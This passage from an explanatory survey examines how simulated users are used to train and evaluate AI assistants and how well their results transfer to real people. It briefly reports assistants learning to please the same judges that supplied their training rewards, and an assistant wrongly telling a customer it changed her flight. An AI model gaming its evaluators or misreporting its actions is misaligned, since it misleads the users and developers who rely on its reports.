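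However, the five-turn conversations in this comparison are separate conversations from the shorter ones. If easy requests tend to end early, the longer conversations contain harder requests, and the weaker assistant might do worse in them even if its errors did not build up. Starting both assistants from the same point in the same conversation would help separate the effect of harder requests from that of accumulated errors.

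Suh and colleagues tested whether a more capable language model plays a more useful user. They scored the trained assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Three language models not used in the training checked each reply against a list of requirements for that conversation, and the assistant whose reply met more of them won the comparison. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, with ties counted, when the model behind the simulated user changed.

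| Model behind the simulated user | Role-player with descriptions | Fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | not tested | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | not tested | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 (a newer and more capable family), 14 billion | 60.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 63.3% | not tested |

The smallest fine-tuned user produced a better result than the largest role-player. Suh and colleagues conclude that size helps only the fine-tuned users. They suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages better. The difference is a little less clear-cut, because size may have helped the role-players slightly, and nearly all the improvement among the fine-tuned users came from the step from 14 to 32 billion parameters. In a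 direct comparison, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 role-player beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version 53.3% of the time, with a margin of 2.7 points.

Compared with training on the simplest role-player, training on the fine-tuned user raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics and coding. This makes sense if the assistant had mainly learned how to respond to people, which matters less for a correct calculation.

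### What people preferred

Finally, 283 people used the assistants to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic from a list and spent at least five turns with two unnamed assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. At every turn the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from it. The study compared three assistants, and at least 90 people judged each pair.

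| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with simplest role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with simplest role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The assistant that scored highest in the cross-model test was also the one people liked best. Participants often described its writing as personal and natural, though some found it too long. Participants liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the role-player, but often found them stiff and full of bullet points.

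The scores poorly predicted the size of the benefit. Training with the simplest role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that role-player and by 12 points with the fine-tuned user, but people showed no clear preference for the trained assistant over the untrained one. One possible reason is that the same judges supplied both the scores and the training rewards, so every trained assistant had learned to produce what those judges rated highly. With the different judges in WildBench, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player beat the untrained one only 55.4% of the time. Developers who use a cross-model test to choose between assistants should therefore score it with judges that were not used in training.

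The agreement with people also rests on only three assistants. No participants used the assistants trained with the two more realistic role-players, so it is unknown how much of the gap real opening messages and descriptions would close for people. Suh and colleagues describe training one assistant for each simulated user, so chance variation between training runs could account for part of a difference this large. A 3-billion-parameter assistant is very small by current standards, and a larger one might already handle vague complaints well enough to gain little from the training. Writing tasks benefited most in WildBench, so the preference may be weaker for other tasks.

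Each conversation continued from the preferred reply, which may have made the weaker assistant look better. When it lost a turn with a bad answer, it carried on from its rival's good one, so its errors had less chance to build up. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user still tended to extend its lead over the conversation, but the trend is uncertain because there were fewer judgements at each turn. A study in which each person talks to only one assistant would measure the effect better.

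A fine-tuned simulated user can also become outdated. The one in this experiment was trained on conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Training an assistant changes how it behaves, and people may write to it differently as a result. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user has to stay realistic as this happens, and suggest retraining it along the way or starting simulated conversations partway through real ones.

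## Comparing simulated users with real participants

A cross-model test produces a table of scores for simulated humans. To check whether these scores hold for people, an experimenter gives some of the same assistants to real participants. She should first write down what the table predicts. In the invented physiotherapy example, assistant A helped the patient simulated human and harmed the myopic one, so she would predict that A helps participants who give the future a lot of weight and harms those who don't. If she waited until she had the results, she could explain almost any outcome by deciding that the participants were more or less patient than she expected.

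### Setting up the experiment

As in simulation, the experiment needs a no-help baseline, so some participants should do the task without an assistant. If people can't do the task alone, as when only the airline's system can change a booking, the existing service has to serve as the baseline instead. Researchers should randomly assign participants to conditions. If patients could choose, for example, the most motivated might all pick the app and recover faster because of their motivation.

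Each participant can use one assistant (a between-person comparison) or several (a within-person comparison). Using several removes much of the variation between people, since a quick typist is quick with all of them. But people improve with practice or get tired, so half of them should use the assistants in the opposite order. If a condition changes people permanently, reversing the order doesn't help, and each person should have only one condition. For example, a patient who has learned from the app to picture his healed shoulder may keep doing so in the weeks without it, which makes the app look less useful than it is.

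Harm is harder to count with people than with simulated humans, who can go through the same episode twice, once with the assistant and once without. Suppose 50% of participants succeed without help and 60% succeed with it. Those averages would be the same whether the assistant helped 10% of people and harmed nobody, or helped 50% and harmed 40%.

The experimenter also needs a rule for stopping the study if it hurts people. Suppose about 5% of patients normally quit their exercises because of pain, and she will stop if at least 4 of the first 20 app users do so. If the app makes no difference, she will stop by mistake 1.6% of the time. If it raises the rate to 30%, she will stop 89% of the time. Stopping early because the results look good requires more caution. If there is no real difference, someone who tests for one at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result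 will still find one about 14% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Before participants meet an assistant, they should do short tasks that measure the traits the simulated humans differed in. Choices between money now and money later give an estimate of patience. Steering towards marked targets shows what a participant thinks the joystick does, as in the work of Reddy and colleagues. To estimate how burdensome an exercise is, the experimenter can ask participants how much they would have to be paid to do ten more minutes of it. She can then compare each participant with a simulated human who has similar traits. If an assistant fails, the comparison will show whether the participants were outside the simulated range or whether people with the simulated traits behave differently from the programs. Errors in these estimates hide part of each trait's effect. If half the variation in measured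 patience is error, patience will seem to matter about half as much as it does.

A researcher should record whether people reached their goal as well as how they rated the assistant, because the two can differ widely. *GAUGE* (2026) measured how often simulated customers were satisfied even though the task had failed. On one of its two measures, this rate was 43.6% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and 66.7% when GPT-5.4 did, with everything else unchanged.

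### How many participants

Suppose participants choose between two assistants, and the experimenter expects 58% of choices to favour one of them, about the preference that Suh and colleagues found among their 283 participants for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. She accepts a 5% risk of finding a preference when there is none, and wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. The number of independent choices she needs is

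n = (1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.58 × 0.42))² / (0.58 − 0.5)² ≈ 304

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. Detecting a 54% preference, half as far from an even split, would take about 1,220 choices.

Asking each person five times is cheaper than recruiting five people, but one person's choices resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.2, the experimenter has to multiply the number of choices by

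1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

She then needs about 547 choices, or 110 people making five choices each. With 20 choices each, she would still need 73 people, and she would need at least 61 however many choices each person made.

When each participant uses both of the assistants being compared, the same correlation reduces the number of people needed, because factors that affect both of a person's results by the same amount cancel out. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% takes about 776 people (388 per group) if each person uses only one assistant, but about 310 if everyone uses both and the correlation is 0.2.

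Even a study with 110 participants can miss rare harms. If none of them suffers a certain injury, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to limit the cost. Researchers can use simulated users to compare assistants broadly, then give people a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard cases. They should report whether the assistants rank in the same order with people as with simulated users.

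### The same customers played by people and programs

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer in τ-Bench with 451 people. For each of 165 airline and retail tasks, three people role-played the customer, talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same assistant.

They combined the results into an index of faithfulness from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of these compare how users write, give information, ask for clarification and react to errors. If simulated users show some behaviour at a rate M and people show it at a rate H, the score is

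100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The fifth part of the index uses the calibration error, which is the average gap between the assistant's success with simulated users and with real users across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely simulated users' survey ratings match people's.

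| | Writing style | Reaction to errors | Calibration error (lower is better) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the user, the assistant's success matched its success with real people as closely as it did when a second group of people took part, but Claude wrote and reacted very differently from people. A newer model wasn't necessarily more faithful. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

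The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. These simulated customers gave all their details at once and stayed cooperative when the assistant made mistakes. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode when asked to identify himself, and took eight turns, whereas GPT-4o explained itself in full sentences and took three.

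Four models specially trained to imitate people or users had the opposite effect, with assistants' success below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following a complicated role. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. An experimenter shouldn't assume that a simulated user is more realistic because assistants do worse with it.

On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was also told to behave more like the people observed in the study. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Overall, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

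Participants' judgments also differed from τ-Bench's automatic check, which compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both measures can be wrong. The check contains known errors and can reject a valid alternative solution. A customer may believe an assistant that wrongly tells her it has changed her flight.

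The participants were playing a role, so they may have been more patient than people with their own money at stake. A language model also screened out conversations in which they seemed to play the role badly. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject the most awkward customers, the true gap between people and simulated users is larger than the study measured.

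### Some people are harder to simulate

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each participant did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-Bench, two harder and two easier, in random order. The assistant was based on GPT-4o.

Changing only the model that simulated the user changed the assistant's success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by several points, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

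Seshadri and colleagues sorted the 18 tasks by how often the assistant had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. On average, the assistant succeeded 50% of the time with this simulated user and 45.2% with American participants. These averages differ by about 5 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points because it ignores the direction of each gap, so opposite gaps don't cancel out. On tasks where the assistant had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans.

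Some of this error would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulated user. If the assistant's true success rate on a task is 20%, there is a 33% chance that it fails in all five runs. The task then counts as having 0% success, and any further testing will seem to contradict the simulation. As with worst-case scores, the remedy is to sort the tasks using one set of runs and then measure simulated success on a fresh set.

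This problem doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated runs. The American rows below include all ages, while the other rows include only people aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Assistant's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
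| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 points, though one group had only 22 members in that age range. All the Standard American English speakers in the analysis were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not significant.

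Changing the simulated user lowered the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. Limiting its politeness lowered the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and home city lowered the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city raised the error by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

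Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the simulated failures and the user alone for 40%. In the conversations with people, they blamed the assistant alone for 24% and the user alone for 62%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the assistant's mistakes and might overlook how often real customers misunderstand it or leave something out.

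### Repeating a reliance experiment in simulation

A simulated user can match the general pattern of people's behavior but still get the effect of a change wrong, and that effect is often what an experimenter wants to know. Wang and Hu (2026) used simulated users to repeat Rel-A.I., a 2025 experiment on when people rely on an AI system's answer, in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* In the original domain study, 50 participants saw questions from five subjects and only the opening words of each answer, which expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. They chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The table shows how often people and two simulated users relied on answers that began with strong certainty.

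| | College mathematics | Law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 83.3% | 6.8 |
| Mistral Small | 43.2% | 33.4% | 9.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 55.2% | 1.8% | 53.4 |

Mistral Small came closest to people across all 15 combinations of subject and certainty, but its rates were still off by 22.5 points on average. Its differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would be off by only 3.5 points on these differences, and that assuming the subject made no difference would give an error of 4.6 points, which is still smaller than Mistral Small's.

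A rank correlation would have hidden these errors. The rank correlation between Qwen 72B's reliance rates and people's was 0.87, where 1 means the same order, but Qwen 72B's rates were off by 30.9 points on average. People relied on 83% to 90% of the answers that began with strong certainty and on 6% to 15% of those that began with weak certainty, so a simulated user that responds to certainty at all will get most of the order right.

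More accurate average rates don't guarantee more accurate differences between subjects either. When Wang and Hu gave Phi 3.5 mini varied personal descriptions, the error in its rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but the error in its differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so a leading commercial model might do better. The human results are also uncertain because Rel-A.I. reported rates for the whole group but not each participant's choices. Wang and Hu therefore had to guess how strongly each person's choices were correlated. In one of their calculations, the number of clear differences between subject areas rose from 10 out of 30 to 14 when they assumed a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.

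### Reacting to a bad assistant

Developers use simulated users to test assistants that nobody has used yet. The simulated user therefore has to react plausibly to an assistant unlike the one in its training data. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes. For each task, participants were randomly assigned a good assistant 80% of the time and a bad one otherwise. The bad assistant subtly misread requests, digressed into fun facts, and used a deliberately weakened search. According to a shorter account of the study, also titled *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), participants knew they were using an experimental prototype that might behave poorly, but not that there were two versions.

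People reported frustration more often with the bad assistant than with the good one (rates of 0.16 and 0.06) and satisfaction less often (0.23 and 0.38). They gave these ratings after each conversation, so the questions didn't interrupt the shopping.

The researchers then ran what they call a counterfactual check. They fitted simulated users only to conversations with the good assistant, had them talk to the bad one, and compared the results with how people had behaved with the bad assistant. One simulated user received three similar human conversations as examples at every turn, another was fine-tuned, and a third had only a prompt.

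The table gives the distance between simulated and human behaviour with the bad assistant, where 0 means identical. For example, a distance of 0.44 for the number of turns means that, after a certain number of turns, the share of conversations that had ended differed by 44 percentage points between simulated users and humans.

| | Prompt only | Examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
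| Number of words | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The simulated user with only a prompt stayed unnaturally polite and patient. Compared with it, the one given examples was closer to people on 10 of 11 measures, and the fine-tuned one on 9. According to the paper's text, examples worked better than fine-tuning on 8 of the 11, but its table shows the reverse. All three simulated users were still far from people on some measures. For comparison, two random samples of human conversations with the good assistant never differed by more than 0.10.

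These distances compare behaviour with the bad assistant, but they don't directly measure the reaction to it. Suppose people accept 60% of the good assistant's recommendations and 50% of the bad one's. A simulated user that always accepts 50% would match people perfectly with the bad assistant without reacting to it at all. To measure the reaction itself, the experimenter should calculate

(simulated bad − simulated good) − (human bad − human good)

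In this example the result is 0 − (−10) = 10 points, which is the full size of the human reaction. Meshi and colleagues do compare the direction of these changes. They report that the simulated users with human data became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did.

A classifier trained on conversations from all three simulated users distinguished them from people with 99% accuracy, and one that only counted words and pairs of words reached 92%. A simulated user can therefore react in roughly the right way and still sound artificial.

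The study also shows why participants should rate their own experience. A language model read the conversations and rated the participants' satisfaction, but its ratings correlated only weakly with the participants' own (a rank correlation of 0.17). Human readers' ratings did no better (0.16). The model's ratings were much closer to the human readers' (0.58), so agreement between outside judges is poor evidence that their ratings reflect how the user felt.

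The study included only one kind of bad assistant, which was deliberately confusing. An assistant that is too wordy or asks one question too many might get a different reaction. Meshi and Goldman say it is still unknown how realistic a simulated user has to be to train a good assistant.

### Four standards of agreement

A simulated user can resemble people in its wording, in the success rate it gives an assistant, in how it ranks several assistants, and in how it responds when the assistant changes. An invented example shows how a simulated user can match people in some of the last three respects but not others. The numbers are success rates in per cent.

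| | No help | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| Easygoing simulated user | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| Indifferent simulated user | 58 | 60 | 59 |
| Volatile simulated user | 40 | 90 | 35 |

The easygoing user's success rates are all 20 points too high, but they correctly show that the new assistant lowers success by 10 points and is worse than no help. The indifferent user's success rate with the old assistant exactly matches that of real participants, but its results don't show the harm the new assistant does. The volatile user's results rank the three conditions correctly but overstate the effect of changing assistants as 55 points rather than 10.

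If a stress test only has to choose between assistants, simulated users need to produce the same ranking as real participants. The ranking should include having no assistant, so that harmful assistants can be identified. Predicting how much a new or repaired assistant will help requires simulated users to respond to the change as real participants would. Claims about absolute numbers, such as that fewer than 1% of customers will fail, require simulated users to succeed as often as real participants. The wording of their messages matters only where it affects what the assistant does. Leaving out the order number can cause a failure, but using unusually many dashes probably won't.

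Zhou and colleagues gave people only one assistant, as did Seshadri and colleagues, so their results concern wording and success rates. They cannot show whether simulated users would have chosen the right assistant. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of assistants that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. In the paper's application, the same language model labels both the simulated and the real users' reactions, so the model's mistakes could make the rankings agree more than they should. A correct ranking of only a few assistants could also be luck, as with the two scratching robots in the virtual-reality study.

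A simulated user may get the ranking wrong because it converses differently from people or because it judges conversations differently. *PRISM-X* (2026) can separate these causes by comparing two conditions. In one, simulated users rank four models after reading a real participant's conversations with them. In the other, they rank the models after holding their own conversations. If they agree with people only when they read the real conversations, the error comes from how they converse.

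Stress tests are also used to support claims about particular kinds of people, such as that assistant A helps patient users and harms impatient ones. The simulated responses must then be right for each kind. Checking this with participants is expensive, because detecting that an assistant's effect differs between two equally large groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. The experimenter can reduce the number by recruiting only very patient and very impatient people, but she will learn nothing about those in between.

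## Why results fail to transfer and what can be done

Suppose the physiotherapy app helps every simulated patient in a cross-model test, and its developers conclude that it will help real patients. Their conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Real patients lie within the range of patients the developers simulated.
2. Their departures from the app's human model combine as they did in the test.
3. They don't change in response to the app in ways the simulated patients didn't.
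4. The score measures what they value.

If the training human and the test humans are based on the same assumptions, a mistake in those assumptions affects both and won't show up in the scores.

### Learners outside the tested range

Many tutoring programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student model in which a pupil either has or hasn't learned a skill, and each exercise has a fixed chance of teaching it to her. The program uses her answers to estimate the probability that she has learned the skill, and moves on once that probability passes a threshold. The simulations in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) included tutors whose student model did not match the pupil. With these tutors, the pupil either learned clearly fewer than the intended 95% of skills or spent more time on exercises than she needed to.

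An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each exercise teaches a skill to a fast learner with probability 0.3 and to a slow learner with probability 0.1. A tutor that sets nine exercises per skill teaches the fast learner 96% of the skills and the slow learner 61%. The slow learner needs 29 exercises per skill to get above 95%, and 20 of those would waste the fast learner's time.

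One remedy is a student model that allows for both kinds of learner and estimates which kind a pupil is. The version in the 2022 paper, which initially treats the two kinds as equally likely, reduced the harm from the mismatch, particularly when there were many skills to learn. In the example, if a quiz shows that a pupil still hasn't learned a skill after five exercises, the probability that she is a slow learner rises from 50% to 78%. If the same happens with a second skill, it rises to 93%.

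But such a tutor considers only the kinds of learner its designer listed. If a pupil had a 0.03 chance of learning a skill from each exercise, the tutor would classify her as slow, and after 29 exercises per skill she would have learned only 59% of the skills.

Simulated pupils can also start with the wrong knowledge. *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (2024) revisits earlier work that compared practising fraction problems in blocks of one type with practising them mixed together. The simulation correctly predicted that real pupils would make fewer errors during blocked practice but do better on a later test after mixed practice. However, the simulated pupils' learning curves were far from the real ones because they started with no knowledge of fractions. They asked for a hint the first time they needed each skill, which the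 researchers counted as an error, while real pupils made mistakes on fewer than half of these first attempts. The simulation was accurate enough for choosing an order of practice but not for estimating how much practice a pupil needed. The researchers now adjust the simulated pupil to each real one.

Sometimes the mismatch comes from the software the pupil uses. In *Model Human Learners* (2025), simulated pupils could make errors that were impossible for real ones, because their version of the tutor always displayed the fields for converting fractions. The version for real pupils hid those fields until the pupil ticked a box to say that conversion was necessary.

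The most direct way to check whether the simulated range is wide enough is to measure the people who will use the assistant. If 40 patients all lie within the range, it's unlikely that more than 7% of all patients lie outside it. This check covers only the traits that were measured. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of language-model tutors, giving a simulated pupil more background detail doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. Profiles, histories and test data each constrain a different part of its behaviour, and only a comparison with real learners shows how much it still differs from them. Teachers still notice that simulated pupils are unrealistically attentive and consistent.

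Widening the range of people an assistant allows for also has drawbacks. The assistant usually takes longer to work out whom it is helping, and the scratching robot that He and colleagues trained with three simulated humans failed in 17% of ordinary episodes.

### Combinations missing from the test

An assistant may cope with an unfamiliar person or unfamiliar surroundings, but not with both at once. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a simple game with two goals, where two players earn a reward only if they both go to the same goal and stay there. All the agents did well with familiar partners and goal locations. Agents that had trained with many partners but always with the same goal locations failed when the goals moved. Agents that had trained with many goal locations, but only with copies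 of themselves, coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, their score was about half that of agents trained with many partners and many goal locations.

Agents trained in a single kitchen in Overcooked, the cooperative cooking game, similarly failed in 100 new kitchens. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and say that almost all of them vary only the partner. But a home robot has to deal with a new person and a new kitchen at the same time.

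A test can include the right combinations of traits but in the wrong proportions. Suppose 20% of patients are impatient and 20% find their exercises very painful. If an experimenter draws the two traits independently, 4% of her simulated patients have both. But if half of the patients in pain are also impatient, perhaps because pain makes it harder to think about next month, the true figure is 10%. If the app harms only people with both traits, the simulation will understate the harm by more than half.

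The experimenter can avoid this by measuring all the traits in the same patients and copying whole profiles into the simulation. A small sample can still miss rare combinations. If 4% of patients have a combination, there is a 20% chance that a group of 40 includes none of them. Copying profiles also doesn't show how a real patient with both traits behaves. To learn that, the experimenter has to observe such patients using the app.

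### People who adapt to the assistant

Agents that learn a cooperative game by playing with copies of themselves tend to develop private conventions. In one Overcooked kitchen, for example, some of the partners that Zhang and colleagues trained usually circled clockwise and others anticlockwise. A person paired with an agent that always goes clockwise can learn to follow it, but many simulated humans can't.

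The researchers compared their method, CECP, with other methods by pairing agents with human proxies, which are networks trained to imitate players recorded in a 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues. The proxies used for testing were trained on only three to five recorded games per kitchen, and they had no memory, so they could not adapt to a partner during a game.

The researchers then recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two kitchens. Each person played one 200-step game with an agent from each of six methods, in random order. For each game, the program picked one of eight agents trained with different seeds. CECP came first with both the proxies and people, and its lead was statistically significant. People also rated it better at adapting to them and less frustrating than the others.

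The proxies therefore identified the best method even though they could not adapt, which is what a developer choosing one agent needs. This is modest evidence, since a random ranking of six methods would have a one-in-six chance of putting the best one first. Each person also played only one game with each agent, which left little time to learn its habits. With more games, people might have adapted to a rival agent well enough to do as well with it as with the best one.

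The study also casts doubt on the common practice of making an agent's training partners as different from each other as possible to prepare it for people. In the two kitchens that people played in, CECP's training partners varied less than those of the three rival methods for which the researchers measured this. CECP's partners scored 0.25 and 0.33, and the others between 0.37 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 means that all partners behave identically. Variety among partners may still help, because CECP's agents had also trained in many different kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next.

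Proxies with memory can react to what a partner has done. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built such proxies for Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. A perfect score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. The researchers first trained networks to imitate people in 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games.

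Imitation alone made fragile partners. When two-player networks played with copies of themselves, they scored 0 in 11% to 18% of games, and three-player networks did so in 66% to 76%. An agent tested with such a partner could fail because of the partner's mistakes. The researchers therefore continued the training by trial and error, minimising

(1 − λ) × (loss from poor play) + λ × (distance from the imitating network)

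where λ sets how closely the proxy has to stick to human habits. Scores of 0 fell below 0.4% for all four proxies. The two-player proxies became slightly worse at predicting people's moves, by 3 and 8 percentage points, but gave hints about as often as people did.

They then tested other agents with the proxies. The table gives average scores for five of these agents, three of which learned from the few thousand human games the researchers released.

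| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to play well with an imitation of people | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Trained with many artificial partners, no human data | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Imitation, then trial and error | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a language model), told the human conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Of these agents, the one that ranked first with two players ranked third with three, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from fourth to first. DeepSeek-R1's narrow lead is uncertain because it played 100 games instead of 1,000. A ranking from one version of a task may therefore not hold for another, even when the proxies are made the same way.

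The study did not include games between people and agents, so nobody knows whether these agents would rank in the same order with human partners. Dizdarević and colleagues call such games the ultimate validation of their proxies. All the recorded games came from one website whose players share a set of conventions, so results with the proxies are weak evidence of how an agent would do with someone who has never learned those conventions. The proxies react to events within a game but start the next one with the same habits, whereas a person remembers an odd partner.

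An experimenter can give a simulated human a rule for adapting to the assistant, as with the simulated walkers who get used to messages. But the rule may be wrong, and people may adapt to a new assistant in ways they had no reason to with earlier ones. A stronger remedy is to let participants use the assistant for as long as real users would, then update the human model from what they did. If developers retrain the assistant on the updated model, people may adapt again, so the check needs repeating after each major change.

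### Scores that miss what people value

The pupils learning fractions made fewer errors during lessons with blocked practice but did better on the test with mixed practice. A developer who scored tutors by errors during lessons would have wrongly chosen blocked practice. The simulation predicted both results correctly, so a better human model would not have prevented this mistake.

*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring in six science courses. A program learned which help to give students during practice, and the researchers randomly assigned more than 166,000 practice sessions either to that program or to randomly chosen help. Depending on the course, the program raised the rate of correct answers on a second attempt by 5.2% to 15.0%, but overall success in the session by only 1.1% to 4.3%. Second-attempt accuracy is easy to improve,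 because a tutor that simply told students the answer would do very well on it and might teach them nothing.

Experimenters should therefore measure a later result that people care about, such as how high a patient can lift his arm after three months, and ask him whether the app was worth having. Later results require larger trials. If an app's effect on arm movement is a third as large as its effect on daily exercise, relative to how much each varies between patients, detecting the effect on arm movement takes nine times as many people.

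No single measure suits everyone either. The Minecraft assistant reduced the number of building actions people needed, which helps a player who wants a finished house but not one who enjoys building. Laidlaw and colleagues also asked participants how helpful the assistant was, which can reveal this conflict. But they told participants which house to build, so the study could not show whether people would choose to use an assistant when playing for pleasure.

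### Errors shared by training and test

A cross-model test protects against a mistake in one human model only if another model in the set doesn't share it. In *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill proposed such a test for tutoring. Because existing ways of estimating a new teaching strategy's effect from a student model can overestimate it, they advised designers to look for a strategy that does well under all the student models tested. Their two case studies, on a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task, show how the test could identify both a strategy that may help real students and one that may not. Two cases are too few to show how often the test's results are right.

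In an invented example, a designer must choose between teaching a skill in one long session and spreading the same exercises over three weeks. The table gives three student models' predictions of test scores a month later.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Learner who forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 90 | 70 | 45 |
| Spread over three weeks | 85 | 66 | 60 |

If she uses only the first two models, the long session scores best in every column, but adding the third model changes her choice. The standard form of Bayesian knowledge tracing doesn't model forgetting, so she could add many more learners of that kind, fast or slow, without discovering her mistake.

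The number of models that agree is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the result is. If five student models each pick the wrong strategy 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 3,000 decisions. But if they share an assumption that is false in one subject out of ten, and always leads to the wrong choice when false, all five will be wrong at least 10% of the time.

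*RankCert* (2026) tests whether a choice of tutoring strategy transfers to learners who learn differently. It compares eight strategies across four subjects, using five families of simulated learners based on different theories of learning. A decision rule is given the results from some families and either picks a strategy or abstains. The experimenter then checks the choice on a family that was left out. Leaving out a whole family is a harder test than leaving out some learners from every family, because the left-out learners may follow different laws. Abstaining is also useful, since a developer who can't tell which strategy is best should run a study with students instead of guessing. But the left-out family is still simulated, and the designers of all five families may have overlooked the same thing, such as boredom.

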